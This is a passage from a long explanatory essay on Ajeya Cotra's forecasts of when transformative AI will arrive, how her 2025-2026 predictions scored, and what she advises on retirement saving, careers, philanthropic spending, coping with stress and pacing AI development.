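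The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the model mostly amounted to an assumption that Moore's Law, the steady fall in the price of computation, would continue. This has mattered little so far, because Moore's Law still holds and AI has advanced quickly. But Nostalgebraist also noted in passing that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers, and this reliance turned out to be the crucial flaw. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, thought the model was overconfident because it used single fixed numbers for rates such as the pace of algorithmic progress. If Cotra had given that pace a range reflecting how little she knew about it, the model would have put more weight on early dates.

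Still, blaming the forecast's error on one wrong number oversimplifies a little. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Cotra's 2022 update listed about five changes that shortened her timelines, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. The most important, her lower bar for transformative AI, came from picturing a specific system that automates AI research. So a concrete story moved the forecast in the right direction before anyone had corrected that rate, which is roughly how Cotra thought stories and models should work together. Because several different adjustments can produce an earlier date, getting 2030 out of the model after the fact is weak evidence that the model is right.

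### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Short-range forecasts are a better test because they can be checked while people still remember what they meant. In December 2024 Cotra answered a survey by the forecasting organisation Sage about the coming year, and in January 2026 scored her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered.

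Cotra expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to grow from $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. Her starting figure may have been too low. If it was really $6.4 billion, as a friend of hers estimated, the growth rate she expected would have produced a forecast of about $24 billion, a much smaller miss. Either way, she overestimated test scores and underestimated revenue, while people usually expect forecasters to do the opposite.

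Cotra predicted that at the end of 2026 the best model would have a time horizon of 24 hours on METR's software tasks, meaning it would complete about half of the tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The record in January was just under five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she guessed higher because progress seemed to have sped up recently.

By early March she had written in Planned Obsolescence that this forecast was much too conservative, though it had not yet been exceeded. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because the tests had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. But the model had completed 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and ten months of the year remained. Cotra now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

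She also suspected that the measure itself might stop working. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but a team can divide a month-long project, and most year-long projects are collections of shorter ones. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of them might therefore manage projects of almost any length. She doubted this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. If it worked even partly, time horizons would rise sharply, and the old trend would be a poor guide to what the agents could do.

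Cotra had also named ten tasks in January. She gave five about an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of 2026 and the other five about 20%. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she reviewed them as of 13 August, with help from two AI models.

| Field | About 80% likely | Status in August | About 20% likely | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
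| Logistics | Organise a child's party for 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Nearly done | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done, but possible by December |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a game as good as an admired one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done in spirit |

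Cotra was unsure about the mathematics paper because AI agents had answered more than a dozen open questions but might not have explained the results well enough to publish them without help. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted.

Ten tasks are little evidence for that conclusion. Her probabilities implied that AI would manage about five by the end of the year. Three-fifths of the time had passed by mid-August, so an even pace would have given three, and she counted about four. A lead of one task is consistent with her estimate, but also with her original forecast being about right. She noted that she had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. For that reason among others, she didn't automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, such as AI taking over nearly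 all AI research, which she had given a 10% chance in January.

The wedding is the hardest of the ten to specify because it involves finding a venue, negotiating with caterers and photographers, and keeping track of 100 guests over many months. Cotra thought AI agents' poor reliability and judgement would cause real trouble on a project of that size. She had described similar faults to Docker in 2022, when she imagined AI stalling because nobody could get rid of its stupid errors.

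## What did Cotra say people should do about it?

If AI stalls, people will still need money to live on in old age. In the Future of Life Institute episode, Cotra said she knew people who weren't saving for retirement because they expected very powerful AI to arrive first. She thought most people should save something even if they found that likely. A 20% chance of reaching 70 in a normal world and wishing they had saved was reason enough, unless they were unusually confident or unusually indifferent to risk. She put the chance of a stall close to 20%.

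### What a 20% chance is worth

A small model makes the argument easier to check. It is an illustration and not Cotra's. Someone saves a share s of their income and spends the rest now. There is a chance p that the savings will matter, and by then each dollar saved has grown to R dollars. The person chooses s to make this as large as possible:

ln(1 − s) + p ln(sR)

The logarithms reflect that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has plenty. Saving slightly more reduces satisfaction today at a rate of 1/(1 − s) and raises expected satisfaction later at a rate of p/s. The two are equal when s = p/(1 + p), which gives the best share to save. If the savings are certain to matter, that share is 50%, which is high because in the model old age lasts as long as working life. If p is 0.2, the best share is about 17%, so a person with a fifth of the chance of needing the savings should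 still save a third as much. The best share doesn't depend on R because a higher return makes each saved dollar worth more later but also means the person needs fewer of them.

Someone indifferent to risk cares only about the average amount of money. To them a saved dollar is worth pR, so saving makes sense only if pR is more than 1. If p is 0.2, savings would have to grow more than fivefold.

The model exaggerates by assuming that a person without savings would have nothing in old age. If they instead have a pension worth 40% of today's income, and savings double, the best choice is to save nothing at p = 0.2 but still 40% at p = 1. Cotra's argument is therefore strongest for people with little besides savings to live on in old age.

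### If AI takes over the wages

All of this assumes that savings will be useless if powerful AI arrives. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said on a podcast in January 2026 that people shouldn't worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because AI and robots would give everyone whatever they wanted (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). The columnist Allison Schrager, who is also optimistic about AI, replied that it can't suspend the basic laws of economics (Schrager (2026), in *Musk is wrong about AI and retirement*). Many people have little room for error. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults had three months' expenses set aside.

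Powerful AI could also make savings more important, because it might do the work that people are now paid for. Maresca (2025) models this in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, taking the arrival dates partly from Cotra's forecasts. When transformative AI arrives in the model, it replaces all human labour, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. In the main version, control is proportional to wealth, so a household that is 10% richer when the AI arrives gets 10% more of the AI labour. Households expect this and compete to save. One-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16%, compared with about 3% if wealth gives no advantage. Everyone consumes less, but no household gains an advantage, because the others have saved more too.

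Maresca assumes the link between wealth and control. If a government gave every household an equal share of the AI labour, the reason to compete would disappear, and Musk's abundance seems to need something like that. The model also assumes every household shares the beliefs of people who follow AI closely, while Maresca thinks most households probably expect things to go on as they are. That makes the model a poor guide to current interest rates. But if someone does expect AI to replace human labour, other people's indifference strengthens the case for saving, because the others won't cancel out the gain by saving too.

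Maresca also keeps the total amount of labour fixed. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) instead treats artificial labour as something that works like a worker but can be owned and accumulated like a machine. People who start with some wealth could then keep buying more artificial labour, while those who start with none would depend on wages or redistribution.

Some of Cotra's acquaintances had invested in AI companies because they thought the market undervalued them. She told Docker this was one way to try to beat the market, but a very volatile one, and that technology shares had recently crashed. AI shares would probably gain most if AI took over a great deal of work, which makes them reasonable insurance for an owner who might lose a salary to automation. They are bad insurance for the normal old age that Cotra was worried about, because they would probably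 do worst if AI progress stalled. An index fund, which was Schrager's choice, offers some protection in both cases.

### Choosing a career

Cotra thought more people should consider learning about AI and seeing whether they could help with the transition, especially those who already wanted to use their careers to do good. Few people were working on it in 2022, and she expected many more to become concerned later, so someone who started early could have an unusually large influence.

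That advantage has shrunk. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter about the pace of AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Some related questions still get little attention, including two that Cotra mentioned in her 80,000 Hours interview: whether AI systems can suffer and how countries should divide up resources in space.

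She didn't think people should choose between AI and other work mainly by their timelines. Hardly anyone is so evenly suited to two fields that a change in the forecast should decide between them. Suppose someone would be five times as effective in public health as in AI research. A forecast that doubles the value of AI research would still leave public health well ahead.

Her own career supports this. In 2025 she said she had underrated mundane things such as who her manager was and how much of the day she spent talking to colleagues. She said she would have rolled her eyes at this at 20, but now she was doing a trial at METR and paying attention to how the work and the people felt.

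### Prepare for the next ten years first

Docker asked what people should do differently if transformative AI were ten years away instead of 30 or 100. Cotra thought people already working on AI safety should change surprisingly little. AI that arrives in 30 years will probably be different from today's, but nobody knows how, so researchers have to imagine something similar either way. She also thought it was productive to work on the first problem they might face. If there is a significant chance of transformative AI within ten years, even 5 or 10%, they should prepare for that. If it doesn't come, they should prepare for the next ten years, and so on. Research done shortly before the technology arrives is more likely to be useful, because people will understand it better by then.

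Nobody following this rule would start a project that takes 15 years to produce results, though some such projects might be worth starting even if an early arrival would make them pointless.

Cotra said it was plausible that people have the most leverage if AI arrives unusually soon, although she gave this a probability below 50%. An early arrival might be riskier, so there would be more risk to remove, and research on existing systems would be better targeted.

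Whether this is right depends on whether the advantages outweigh the lower probability. In an invented example, AI has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, with a 40% risk of catastrophe if it does, and an 80% chance of arriving later, with a 10% risk. Work that removes a tenth of the risk lowers it by four percentage points if AI comes early and by one if it comes late. Multiplied by the probabilities, both come to 0.8 points, so even a small benefit from better targeting favours the early case. If the chance of early arrival were 15%, work aimed at the early case would have to be about 1.4 times as effective as work aimed at the late case to match it. At 5%, it would have to be nearly five times as effective, which would be hard to achieve with less time to finish the work. Cotra's timelines in 2022 implied a chance of a little over 20% by 2032, so her claim was reasonable on her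 own numbers, but it is harder to defend at the 5% she also mentioned.

Preparing for an early arrival looks wise in hindsight. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. If they are right, ten years is now far too long a planning period, though working on the next problem first still makes sense.

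### When a funder should spend

Timelines matter more to a philanthropist, who can move money between causes far more easily than a person can change careers. Cotra told Docker that a philanthropist should spend more on AI now if timelines are short, but if they are long, should save more and put more into building a community of people who could work on the problem later.

By 2025 her view was more complicated. She told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy's best plan might be to have billions of dollars ready for "crunch time", the period when AI has automated most AI research but isn't yet too powerful to control. At the time, more than 80% of its grant money went to salaries. At crunch time, she said, AI might do the work better than most of the people being funded, and the money should mostly go towards running AI systems on problems such as AI safety and pandemic defence. So short timelines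 can also be a reason to save, if a dollar will buy much more useful work in five years than it does today.

The plan could fail if the leading company kept its best model to itself or charged more than a foundation could pay. Cotra suggested holding shares that rise with the price of computation, or even buying chips and renting them out until they were needed. Open Philanthropy's usual way of making grants was another obstacle. A fairly junior employee would find a possible grant and then persuade two to four layers of managers, and Cotra didn't think that would work for a billion-dollar decision. Some preparations have to start before crunch time, because stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment take years to build, and AI might be able to help design a weapon before it can help run a factory.

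### Stress, and what helps with it

When Docker asked how people could cope with all this, Cotra said she had no great strategies. Picturing her life 20 years ahead gave her a feeling of "frenzy and panic", and it had been hard on her mental health for a couple of years. Keeping up with AI news felt like trying to outrun something much larger than herself.

She did sometimes find one thought helpful. Most people expect humans to go on living short lives of joy and suffering until humanity dies out, perhaps in a few thousand or tens of thousands of years. Cotra saw the coming chaos as a result of a real chance of something much better. AI might help cure cancer, end infectious disease, and make energy and food cheap enough for everyone. Good meat substitutes could end factory farming. Further off, people might live as digital minds, able to choose how they look or to fly, provided the law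 protected them from mistreatment.

She also suggested, as a more controversial point, that technology improves people's values, because people who are secure find it easier to care about strangers. Factory farming counts somewhat against this, since rich societies built it and technology made it possible. The broader hope is easier to defend, but how comforting it is depends on how likely someone thinks the good outcome is.

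In 2025, she described more ordinary things that had helped her. She had taken four months off from September 2024, moved into a new group house and, for a while, exercised regularly. When she returned, she worked closely with a new manager, did more work than before her break and found it less hard. She still often lay awake thinking about her job. She had belonged since her teens to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and she wished it had something like a church where people could reflect on these questions together.

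Cotra told Docker that the prospect of transformative AI needn't change much in many people's personal lives. It might make some of them reconsider what matters to them, as a cancer diagnosis does.

### Could people opt out?

Docker asked whether it was immoral for competing companies to create such a high-stakes situation, and whether people should be able to opt out, as the Amish have with much modern technology. Cotra didn't think taking part in technological progress was immoral. She would have preferred slower AI progress, but thought the argument for it was complicated and saw no use in accusing people of wrongdoing for disagreeing with it or not having thought about it. This is fair to individuals, but Docker had said he wasn't blaming any particular person or company, and competition can produce a bad result even if everyone in it behaves decently.

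She was more hopeful about opting out. Technology might make it easier than it has been, for example by letting digital people live elsewhere and leave an "Amish Earth" to those who wanted one. The politics would be much harder. She expected people to adopt new technology to different degrees, with more holding back than today because the changes would be much more frightening. Some might choose to live roughly as a wealthy person in a rich country does now.

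Living that way would still require land and an income, which could be hard to get if human work had lost its value. People also can't escape a catastrophe by refusing to use the technology that causes it. The Amish can do without cars, but a war or a pandemic would still reach them. So people who opted out of AI would still have a strong interest in how carefully everyone else developed it.

### From wanting it slower to having a way to slow it

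Cotra pointed out in 2025 that people disagree about whether to speed up or slow down AI partly because they expect different things to happen if nobody intervenes. People who want to accelerate AI often expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread and would like to cut that to 35, while people worried about catastrophe expect the transformation to take perhaps a year and would like it to take ten.

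People also disagree morally about the harm of delay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long thought that holding back AI would deprive people of its benefits, and mentions his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must now improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, goes further and thinks that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than the risk of stopping it too much, because a society that had stopped would be unlikely to stay that way for long. That is a good reason not to fear losing the technology forever. But people whom AI could have saved would still die during the delay, so the case for slowing down depends on how much danger the extra time would remove.

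In 2022 Cotra had said only that she would prefer slower progress. By October 2025 she was saying that if a clear early warning showed AI was about to go from automating AI research to vastly superhuman ability within a year, she would vote to stretch that year to 10 or 20 years. She preferred moving forward slowly to a long pause, because she worried that a sudden jump would follow the pause.

The signers of the July 2026 letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down, but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. They said the world didn't yet have those tools, Fortune (2026) reported. The blog Noahpinion replied that slowing AI shouldn't be taken lightly, and asked what "pacing" would mean. Someone could agree with the signers that automated AI research is close and dangerous but doubt that their proposal is a good way to deal with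 it.

In August, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she was very glad to see growing energy behind building the option to pace AI progress. This is a weaker position than wanting AI to go slower, since people can build the option and never use it. It is also more practical, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. In November, Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which comes close to the early warning she had described a year earlier.
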